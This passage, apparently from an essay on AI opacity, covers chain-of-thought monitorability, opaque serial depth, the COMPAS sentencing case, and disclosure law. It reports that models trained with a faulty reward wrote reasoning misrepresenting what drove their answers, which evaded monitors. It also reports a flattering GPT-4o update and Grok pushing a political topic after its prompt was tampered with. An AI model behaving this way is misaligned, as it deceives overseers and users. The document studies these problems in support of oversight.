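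This makes part of a model's work readable, but the text isn't necessarily a faithful account of that work. If a problem has only three steps, the model can settle the answer before it writes anything, and the reasoning it then writes may have no effect on the answer. When the model does need the text, it writes down results but not the calculations between them. A reader may see that 17 × 23 came to 391 without learning how the layers multiplied the numbers.

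### Counting the unread steps

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned this argument into a measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest stretch of step-by-step computation with no intermediate result a person can read.

If each layer counts as one step, a 40-layer model that writes one token at a time has a depth of about 40, however long its answer is, because each readable token ends the chain of unreadable steps. A 40-layer denoising model that passes unreadable vectors through 20 rounds has a depth of 20 × 40 = 800. If people find a way to read those vectors as words, the depth falls back to 40, even though the model performs the same computation.

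Layers are a rough unit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to a single number. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step. Adding up 1,024 numbers therefore counts as ten steps, because a computer can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on.

A network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Here a circuit is any arrangement of elementary operations, not the part of a network that carries out one behaviour. Computing the exclusive-or network's output, y = h₁ − 2h₂, from its formulas takes five steps: adding the inputs, subtracting 1, replacing a negative result with zero, doubling it, and subtracting. But y depends only on the sum of the inputs, and a simple function of one number counts as one step, so two steps are enough.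 Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is usually impractical, so researchers report upper bounds on depth.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound is 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth. Other designs could raise the depth far more. A model that feeds back its last vector instead of a token adds a full pass's depth with every step of reasoning. A model that stores unreadable vectors in a lasting memory has no fixed limit.

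Someone still has to decide what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can use the text to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or whether training mostly pushed it to resemble human writing.

### How DiffusionGemma writes

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) applied the measure to a text diffusion model, the kind of model Kasa and colleagues used as a classifier. DiffusionGemma uses the same basic transformer as Gemma 4 26B A4B, which writes one token at a time.

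DiffusionGemma fills a "canvas" of 256 positions, starting from random tokens. In each round, the transformer computes probabilities for every position, and each position can attend to all the others. The program keeps the tokens predicted with the most confidence and replaces the rest with new random ones. Any token can still change in a later round. The process takes at most 48 rounds, and usually 12 to 16. For a longer answer, the model starts a fresh canvas and treats the finished one as part of the prompt.

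The model also passes a vector for each position from one round to the next. This vector is the average of all the token vectors in the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability at that position. If a position has a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", its vector is 0.6 times the "cat" vector plus 0.4 times the "dog" vector. A person reading the canvas sees at most one of the two words, so the model could be using information that never appears in the text.

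| Model | Upper bound on depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if nobody can read the vectors | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read them | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The figure of 608,016 assumes the model runs all 48 rounds. With the usual number of rounds, it would be about a third as large. The bounds are also loose. The counting program includes a sorting operation that only makes the model run faster, which probably helps explain why the larger Gemma 4 31B has a bound of just 13,750.

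### Reading the vectors as words

Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors contain anything besides a few likely words. They kept only the tokens with a probability of at least 3% and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Keeping only the eight most probable tokens also worked. So, on average, a short list of words contains what the model needs from one round to the next.

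A short list of words could still be meaningless to people, so the researchers checked what the words were, using 800 prompts from real conversations. With the 3% threshold, even in the first rounds, more than 85% of the tokens matched the final word at that position or within ten positions of it, or were similar to one of those words. With the top eight, many tokens fitted none of these categories, especially in late rounds, when one word had nearly all the probability and the other seven had almost none.

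Some of these matches are probably due to chance, since a comma or "the" appears within ten positions of almost any place in an English text. But the result suggests that the vectors mostly hold guesses about the wording.

Engels and colleagues also had another AI model read the models' written output and answer questions about it, such as whether a hint in the prompt had influenced the answer. The score multiplies the share of cases with such an influence that the reader detects by the share of cases without one that it rules out, so 80% and 90% give 0.72. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same, although DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought, which are usually less informative. However, the answers ran over many canvases, and DiffusionGemma works much like an ordinary model from one canvas to the next, so the test could miss a loss of readability *within* a canvas.

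### Words out of order

Engels and colleagues distinguish between understanding snapshots of a computation and understanding the algorithm that connects them. An ordinary language model writes its text in order, so a reader at least knows that only earlier words could have influenced a given word. In DiffusionGemma, later words can also influence earlier ones.

The researchers asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. Its first answer was 9. Over the next three rounds it filled in the reasoning below and changed the answer to 8. Anyone who read only the finished text would think the answer had come first.

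In another example, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next terms, and then replaced it. The 3 appears in the intermediate canvases but not in the finished text, and checking the canvases means reading a dozen or more versions of the same passage.

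Engels and colleagues conclude that DiffusionGemma keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought, but warn that this depends on particular design and training choices. Its vectors are averages of word vectors, which keeps them close to words. A different design, a much larger canvas, or a lot of training that rewarded only correct answers could make the vectors unreadable.

DiffusionGemma also differs from Gemma 4 in its training objective, since it learned to remove noise and Gemma 4 learned to predict the next token. If DiffusionGemma had been much harder to read, nobody could have said which change was responsible. Since it wasn't, neither change seems to have reduced its readability much, unless their effects cancelled out.

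### A rule for models that don't exist yet

Engels and colleagues needed a finished model to study, but Sheffield, Westover and colleagues wanted a rule that a company could apply before training. Their paper, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Under their rule, a point in the computation counts as readable if the model's initial training on human material taught it to produce such material there. It no longer counts if the developers later add new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens, or change the model so that it treats the words as some other kind of data.

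Applying the rule takes three kinds of information. The architecture gives the number of steps in a pass, and the training recipe shows which outputs count as readable. The deployment configuration matters because the same network becomes deeper if the company runs its layers in a loop more times or lets it store unreadable memories. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, the depth is roughly

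L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 40 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 131,072 tokens, this is 40 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 3,280. Doubling the length of the text adds only 40 steps, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Passing unreadable vectors through 20 rounds would raise it to 65,600.

Sheffield and colleagues allow more work in each step than Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so they get a depth of 1,954 for the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters instead of 4,490. Depths are therefore comparable only if researchers count steps the same way.

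Among open-weight models that reason in words, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. Depth closely followed the number of layers, with some exceptions, and had grown slowly in recent years. It rose with roughly the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token, so a model that used 16 times as many would be only about twice as deep. Making an ordinary transformer bigger therefore adds many parts to understand but few consecutive steps that aren't written in words.

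One exception, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, exposed a flaw in the measure. The model runs a 100-step rescaling procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, for 12,200 steps in all. But each run starts from only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it can't contain any hidden reasoning. Kimi-K3's extra depth is more worrying because its form of attention carries a running summary from token to token.

Under the rule, DiffusionGemma counts as very deep because the vectors it passes on aren't words. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that people can often read these vectors, but expect the methods for doing so to work less well on larger models. A diffusion model that passes on only tokens counts as shallow, although they suspect that its reasoning would also be harder to follow than ordinary text. DiffusionGemma's depth is therefore either 23,571 or 608,016, depending on whether "readable" describes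 what people can read today or how the developers built the model.

The biggest omission is ordinary post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. If this training turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the model's depth under the rule stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because otherwise nobody could apply the rule in advance, and companies would have a reason to train models to write neat English whether or not it was accurate. But the rule therefore measures only how much reasoning *could* go unread between words, not whether the words make sense.

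### When only the answer earns a reward

Developers now train most reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model writes a chain of thought z and an answer y to a question x, and a program rewards it if the answer is correct. The expected reward is the probability of the correct answer, summed over everything the model might write on the way to it:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x, z)

This formula does not depend on whether a person can read z. If a plain chain of thought and a garbled one both lead to the right answer 90% of the time, the expected reward is 0.9 for either. In supervised training on plain solutions, by contrast, the loss on the plain text rises from 0.69 to 4.61 if its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01.

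*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves a general version of this: rewarding only answers allows unlimited drift away from human language, while supervised training limits it. The paper also proves that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and concludes that developers may have to choose between readable reasoning and performance.

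That conclusion goes further than the proof. Sullivan and Koller measure drift over reasoning and answers together, and it grows without limit as the model stops producing any one thing that people sometimes write, even a wrong answer. A model that reasoned in perfect English and never made a mistake would therefore count as having drifted infinitely far. They reply that if people usually fail at a task, a model that writes what people would write and still gets the right answer must be using the words differently. This is a fair point about such tasks, but it doesn't show that clear reasoning has to reduce accuracy in general.

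In their experiments, drift was greater under reinforcement learning than under supervised training when the task was new to the model and it had to find a method instead of improving one it already had. Separate runs on the same data drifted in different ways. Extreme cases also occur in commercial models. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's reasoning that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." They cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing unreadable passages made models' answers considerably worse, so these passages were apparently useful to the models.

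### Does the text become less readable or less faithful?

*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning generally makes chains of thought less informative. They disagree partly because they measure different things.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a fairly direct test of how the training objective affects readability. A 7-billion-parameter model increasingly mixed languages during reinforcement learning. When the researchers added a reward for keeping to one language, the mixing stopped getting worse. The model did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. A small change to the objective therefore fixed this readability problem, although text in one language can still be unfaithful to the model's reasoning.

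Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weaker models could finish problems when given parts of 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open-weight models. They left out commercial models whose makers release only summaries of the reasoning. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the weaker models less, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and came 11th for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate and came first. The models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but Kimi's result shows that an accurate model can write helpful reasoning.

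Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use the reasoning they write (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*). They cut a chain of thought short at different points, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much its probability for the final answer changed. If the probability hardly changes, the model's answer was fixed before it wrote the reasoning. After reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model's reasoning text had less effect on its answers in 19 of them. In 17, another model was also less able to work out the answer from the text.

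For the puzzles where both scores ended up low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well. This fits the argument about depth, since the text is unnecessary if the model's layers can do all the steps. A small amount of supervised training on good examples beforehand raised both scores. Adding the scores to the reward also raised them, without lowering accuracy.

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that reinforcement learning often makes reasoning more informative at first. They used the same kind of score as Engels and colleagues, from 0 to 1. It rose by 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by another 0.09 in the next 500 when the training data was varied, but rose by 0.11 and then fell by 0.04 when the data was only mathematics. The contrast between early and late training is partly a result of the method, because Xiong and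 colleagues took the highest early score and measured later changes from it. The effect of the data is more convincing, and it had no consistent relation to how capable the models became.

The clearest evidence that the objective matters comes from *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026). Yan and Hewitt trained copies of the same models on the same prompts with either a correct reward or a faulty one. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the faulty reward favoured answers that exceeded it. Models trained with the faulty reward wrote up to three times the permitted length, even though their reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit. Across three tasks, another model that read the reasoning detected only 18% of the cases in which the answer served the faulty reward instead of the stated task.

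This text is readable but misrepresents what determines the answer. Architecture and size can't explain the mismatch, since the copies differed only in their reward. When Yan and Hewitt added a description of the likely reward to the prompts during training, the models wrote about it in their reasoning, and their scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) similarly reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can leave shortcuts largely unmentioned, and that changing the training makes them more visible in the text.

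### An unexplained decline

In a commercial model, outsiders often can't separate these causes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than its predecessor's. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which means running the same layers several times before writing a token, and that part of its reasoning therefore isn't in words. Several OpenAI researchers criticised the reporting. The company's chief scientist said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

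Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that reusing layers adds unread computation just as extra layers would, and doesn't by itself stop a model from writing out its reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed significantly to the decline, but they call the cause unclear. Reinforcement learning could have had the same effect without any added layers.

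## A secret risk score and language models run as a service

OpenAI's engineers can look up how often Astra runs its layers, but outsiders can't. Secrecy can make a system opaque even when its workings are simple enough to follow by hand. A well-documented example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime.

### What the company kept secret

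Northpointe, a company now called equivant, developed COMPAS in 1998. By 2018 COMPAS had scored more than a million offenders, according to IEEE Spectrum. Officials fill in a long questionnaire using the defendant's criminal file and an interview, and a program rates risks such as violent reoffending from 1 to 10.

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) reproduce the formula that Northpointe's guide gives for the violent score. With a separate weight w for each input, it is:

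raw score = −w₁ · age − w₂ · age at first arrest + w₃ · history of violence + w₄ · vocation and education + w₅ · history of noncompliance

The last three inputs are subscales, which the program calculates from the questionnaire. It then compares the raw score with other people's to get a number from 1 to 10. Northpointe lists the questions behind each subscale in its documentation but treats the weights and the rest of the calculation as a trade secret.

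The public doesn't know the real weights, so suppose they are 0.05 for age, 0.03 for age at first arrest and 0.2 for history of violence. Two men were first arrested at 18, and both score 3 for history of violence and zero on the other subscales. The 20-year-old gets −1.00 − 0.54 + 0.60 = −0.94, and the 40-year-old gets −2.00 − 0.54 + 0.60 = −1.94. Anyone who had the weights could see that the whole difference comes from age.

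COMPAS is not a neural network. Rudin and colleagues describe it as the product of years of sociological research rather than machine learning, while the company has described it as logistic regression on a few transformed inputs. Either way, it has no hidden layers and very few parameters.

### State v. Loomis

In 2013, Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all its scales. The judge cited these ratings, Loomis's record and the seriousness of the crime when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

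Loomis argued on appeal that he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret score. His expert witness pointed out that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence, and no justice dissented. The COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers about Loomis's past, including 12 arrests, and the court reasoned that he could have corrected any mistakes in them. He and the judge had seen the same report. The judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without it.

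Loomis could check the answers but not how COMPAS turned them into a score. He could confirm that the police had arrested him 12 times, for example, but he couldn't find out how much those arrests had raised his score. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only compared men with other men. Anyone with the full method could have settled this quickly. The court left the point open and held that using gender either way was acceptable because it made the score more accurate.

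The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report must also carry written warnings, including one that the company has kept the weights secret. A judge who reads this warning has reason to be careful, but still can't tell from it whether a score is likely to be too high or too low.

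Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. At the hearing, the justices repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers. They had also turned down Northpointe's offer to submit a brief about it, so they were partly responsible for not understanding it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

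### Two facts about a defendant

If COMPAS predicted much better than any public method, courts might have a reason to accept the secrecy. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested whether it did, using defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each of 400 online workers read short descriptions of 50 defendants from a pool of 1,000, so about 20 workers judged each defendant. A description contained seven facts, including age, sex and criminal history but not race. The workers predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years.

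Dressel and Farid also fitted two logistic regressions, one using the same seven facts and the other using only age and the number of previous convictions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | About 65% |
| One participant, on average | 62.1% |
| The participants' pooled answers | 67% |
| Regression on seven facts | 66.6% |
| Regression on two facts | About 67% |

*Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* (Chicago Policy Review, 2019) gives the figure for the seven-fact regression, and *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (Route Fifty, 2018) gives the one for two facts. None of the methods is very accurate. In these data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so someone who always predicted "no new crime" would have been right about 49% of the time for black defendants and 61% for white defendants.

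In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that most of the questionnaire concerns a defendant's needs, such as treatment, and that the risk score has only six inputs. It also suspected that Dressel and Farid had built and tested the two-fact formula on the same data, which could make the formula look more accurate than it was. The company took the similar accuracy as confirmation that COMPAS works well.

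The correction about inputs is fair. The suspicion about testing probably matters little, because a formula with two facts has only three numbers to adjust, one for each fact and a constant, which is far too few to memorise the outcomes of thousands of defendants. A test in another state would still be useful. The last argument is true, but if a public formula works equally well, accuracy is no reason to keep the secret one.

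*A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, by Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who have no ties to the company behind COMPAS, defends risk scores against the claim that untrained people predict just as well. Participants in Dressel and Farid's study saw only relevant facts, learned after each answer whether they had been right, and could earn a $5 bonus for exceeding 65% accuracy. Judges, by contrast, get a lot of irrelevant information and rarely find out what happened later. Individual participants also did significantly worse than COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) found in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* that algorithms predicted better than people on three other datasets.

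These are good objections to replacing scores with untrained people, but they don't affect the two-fact formula, which is an algorithm too.

The simple formula is as accurate as COMPAS, but that doesn't make it an explanation of COMPAS. Two methods that each misclassify about 35% of defendants could misclassify entirely different people, and would then disagree on about 70% of defendants. A court could use the two-fact formula instead of COMPAS, but Loomis couldn't have used it to find out why COMPAS rated him high-risk.

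### Secrecy misled the analysts too

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County and concluded that black defendants got higher scores than white ones after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. To allow for age, ProPublica had to assume how the score depends on it.

Rudin and colleagues tried to work out this dependence from the same data by plotting raw scores against age and looking at the lowest score at each age. The people with these scores often had no criminal history, so age should have been the only part of the formula that added to their scores, and the lower edge of the plot should show its effect. The edge was curved, but it would be a straight line if Northpointe's published formula were right.

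After subtracting this curve, they found that the scores didn't necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. ProPublica's assumption about age had probably misled it. But Rudin and colleagues also had to make assumptions that they can't confirm without the real formula, for instance that the data contain someone with the lowest possible risk at most ages. Their result also doesn't address ProPublica's separate finding that COMPAS more often wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk.

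They also found people with long criminal histories and low risk scores. Nobody outside the company can tell whether these scores come from typing errors, gaps in the data or an odd formula applied correctly.

Even the number of inputs is hard to establish. Dressel and Farid put it at 137, while equivant put it at six. Rudin and colleagues counted up to 26 questionnaire items behind the violent score, which enter the published formula through three subscales. Some of the disagreement probably arises because a subscale can be counted as one input or as many.

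### The case for simple public models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes models that are too complicated for anyone to understand from models that are merely proprietary. Deep networks tend to be too complicated. The COMPAS risk score, judging by its documentation, would be easy to understand if the company published it.

Rudin's alternative is a short list of rules that a computer finds in the data. One such list predicts an arrest within two years for:

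- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, found lists like this to be as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data. Their program searches for the list that minimises

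share of wrong predictions + λ · number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to lower the error by at least one percentage point to be included. If a list of three rules is wrong 35.0% of the time, its total is 0.380. A fourth rule that lowered the error to 34.5% would raise the total to 0.385, so the program would leave it out. The program can also prove that no other list built from the same possible conditions has a lower total.

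A judge can apply such a list without a calculator and can see what it leaves out. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who assumes that the score already reflects the crime's seriousness may give that seriousness too little weight.

Rudin also argues that long questionnaires invite typing errors. If 1% of answers are wrong, a form with 130 answers has a 73% chance of containing at least one error. That figure overstates the chance that an error affects the score, since most answers aren't used to calculate it. If the score uses 26 answers, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is 23%, and if it uses three, the chance is about 3%.

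Companies have little reason to sell a model that anyone could copy from a page. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally good interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require sellers to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. Nobody can change their age or erase a past conviction to game a published score, which weakens one argument for secrecy.

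The company's researchers replied that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and scoring, and that the formula in the guide was an informal description for practitioners. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered that the agency's access doesn't extend to the person being scored, and that practitioners could easily take an equation literally. They welcomed the company's plan to publish the model under patent, which would protect the business without hiding the formula. They don't recommend their own rule list for use in court, and present it only as a model that people can criticise because they can see it.

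If the company's account is right, COMPAS was opaque to Loomis but transparent to the Wisconsin authorities. Architecture, training objective and scale can't explain that difference, because the formula was the same for both.

### Open weights and a hosted service

Rudin's remedy works best for data with a few meaningful columns, such as age and previous offences. Nobody has a short list of rules that can write an essay or fix a program, so publishing a language model means publishing billions of weights.

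OpenAI has done this with some models but not others. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with 117 billion parameters. OpenAI reported that it nearly matched o4-mini on the main tests of reasoning. People could use o4-mini only through the company's own services. The two models differ in more than access, but comparing them shows what an outsider gains from open weights.

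| | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone can download them | OpenAI keeps them |
| Training data | General description only | General description only |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the model writes it | In ChatGPT, OpenAI adds one that users don't see |
| Raw chain of thought | Visible in full | Users see at most a summary |
| Version changes | A downloaded copy stays the same | OpenAI controls which version runs |

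A researcher who has a model's weights can record every activation, switch off a unit and see what changes, or train a probe. Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B and Carmichael's comparison of Pythia models depended on this access. An outsider using a hosted model can only send in text and study the output.

The developer of an open-weight model may still withhold other parts of it, such as the training data. OpenAI described the training data for gpt-oss-120b as mostly English text with an emphasis on science, mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but didn't publish it. An outsider who finds an odd claim in the model's output therefore can't search the training texts for its origin.

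Outsiders who have the raw chain of thought can test whether the model uses what it writes, as Yu and colleagues did. They can't run this test on a summary, because the model never used it.

Version changes make experiments harder to repeat. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made its answers excessively flattering, and withdrew the update within days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so someone who measured its behaviour before and during the update would have got different results without knowing that the model had changed. OpenAI offers programmers dated versions of many models, which reduces this problem for them until the company retires a version.

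### An instruction in the system prompt

A system prompt is text that the operator of a language model places before the user's message. The network processes it like any other input, so the probability of an answer y depends on the system prompt s, the user's message x and the parameters θ:

p(y | s, x; θ)

In an ordinary chat, a user sees only x and y. If the answers suddenly change, either s or θ could be responsible.

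On May 14, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began inserting comments about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated posts, including questions about baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its normal review early on May 14 and changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks on changes to them and set up a team to monitor the bot around the clock.

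Suppose an investigator had a complete copy of the weights but not the new prompt. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the model brings up South Africa in 1 of 1,000 unrelated replies under the old prompt and in 300 of 1,000 under the new one. The investigator would run the model under the old prompt, find 1 case in 1,000 and be unable to reproduce what people had seen on X. Even a perfect map of the network's circuits wouldn't reveal the new instruction, because it was in the prompt rather than the weights.

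An investigator with both the weights and the prompt could run the same questions with and without the added line to see how much of the change it caused. The comparison would also show how the network contributed, since an instruction has an effect only if training has made the model follow instructions. Another model might have ignored the line or applied it only to questions about South Africa.

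Outsiders couldn't do any of this at the time and had to rely on xAI's explanation. Some users asked Grok itself and got replies about instructions from its creators, but a model's description of its own prompt isn't reliable evidence. Publishing the prompts helps, as long as the company actually uses the published text.

### Scoring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies tell the public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies by disclosing a particular fact about how it built its main model, what the model is like or how people use it. For example, one indicator in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) is whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data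 labour.

The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. IBM came first in 2025 with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Wan and colleagues found companies least open about their training data, the computation used in training, how people use the models, and the effects of that use.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added indicators and made several existing ones stricter. The team also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which lowered the average. The fall from 58 to 40 therefore doesn't mean that companies disclosed a third less.

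How the team got its information may also have affected the ranking. Seven companies, including IBM and OpenAI, submitted reports on their own models, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The team wrote the reports for the other six, including xAI and Midjourney. A company that writes its own report can disclose new information in it, while one that doesn't gets credit only for what the team can find.

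A high score also doesn't mean anyone understands the model. A company could disclose its data sources, wages and energy use without knowing why the network answers as it does.

### What EU law requires

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case (C-203/22) much like the credit card case that is Müller's example of shallow opacity. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had rated her a poor credit risk. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the case was about what Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had made the assessment, had to tell her.

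The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

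This gives her more than Loomis got in Wisconsin, where he received his answers and his score but no explanation of how the answers led to the score. Loomis might still have lost in Europe, because the EU has separate data protection rules for criminal justice.

The ruling also partly addresses Rudin's complaint that it wasn't clear in 2018 whether EU law required explanations to be faithful to the model. The words "actually applied" suggest that a merely plausible explanation isn't enough.

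But a company could probably satisfy much of the ruling without understanding its own network. To tell an applicant that another €200 of monthly income would have been enough, it only has to enter different incomes and see when the result changes. That information is true and useful to the applicant, but it doesn't explain why the result changes at that income. Rudin adds that the smallest change differs from person to person, since one may find it easier to earn more and another to pay off a debt.

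Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that put new general-purpose models on the market to keep technical documentation for the authorities, covering the model's architecture, number of parameters, training process and data. They must also give information to businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of the content used for training. For older models, they have until August 2027 to comply. Makers of free and open-source models whose weights, architecture and usage information are public are exempt from the duties towards authorities and other businesses, unless the model poses a systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

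In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate these models itself and to fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, include documentation, automatic logs and instructions that help users interpret the output. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

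Most of this information goes to regulators and business customers. The public gets the summary of training content, which covers one of the gaps that remain even with gpt-oss-120b. Nobody has to publish weights, system prompts or raw chains of thought.

### When access is not enough

A sceptic could say that access hardly matters for a large network, because people who have all the weights still can't interpret them. Anthropic's tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku supports this, since it usually failed to explain the model's output satisfactorily even with complete access.

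Secrecy and complexity are separate obstacles, and a system can have either without the other:

| | Simple enough to follow | Too complex to follow in full |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Two-fact formula | gpt-oss-120b |
| Secret | COMPAS | o4-mini |

Publishing COMPAS would remove nearly all of a defendant's difficulty in seeing how it calculates a score. Publishing the weights of o4-mini would remove much less of the difficulty in seeing how it produces an answer, so the sceptic is right that publication has very different effects in the two cases. But researchers could then use their tools on o4-mini, and even better tools would not help outsiders while the weights stayed secret.

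Some questions can also be answered without reading the network. A line of ordinary text in the prompt caused the Grok episode, and anyone who had the prompt could have understood it in seconds. They would not have needed the weights, and the weights alone would not have revealed the cause.

*The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) goes further and argues that opacity always comes from the balance of power between those who control a system and those it affects, never from technical complexity. People choose to build and use a system, so they must have reasons for thinking it fit for its purpose, and others can demand to see those reasons and the tests behind them. Kroll describes using a system without understanding it well enough as malpractice rather than inscrutability.

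This describes COMPAS well. It also offers a practical way to hold companies responsible for networks that nobody can fully explain, since a regulator can check a network's test results without tracing its circuits. But it doesn't supply the missing explanation. Anthropic had full control over Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its researchers still couldn't say why it gave most of its answers. Kroll could reply that choosing to use such a model was itself an exercise of power. That would establish who is to blame for the opacity without explaining what prevents people from understanding the model.

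Mann and colleagues suggest checking first whether someone is deliberately hiding how a system works, and then whether experts can understand it. For COMPAS, the main obstacle is deliberate secrecy. Secrecy is also an obstacle with a hosted language model, but an investigator who stopped there would miss the model's complexity. Outsiders can't examine that complexity directly, so they have to judge it from open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b and from what the company's researchers choose to publish.

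## Black hole images and computer-checked proofs

Whether people with full access to a network need to understand it may depend on what they use its output for. In a July 2026 paper, Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers could trust an opaque network to make pictures of black holes, provided they can use other evidence to find its mistakes.

### From scattered radio signals to a picture

The Event Horizon Telescope is a group of radio telescopes around the world that observe the same object together. They can resolve roughly as much detail as one Earth-sized telescope. But they cover only a few points of a dish that size, so many different pictures fit the data equally well.

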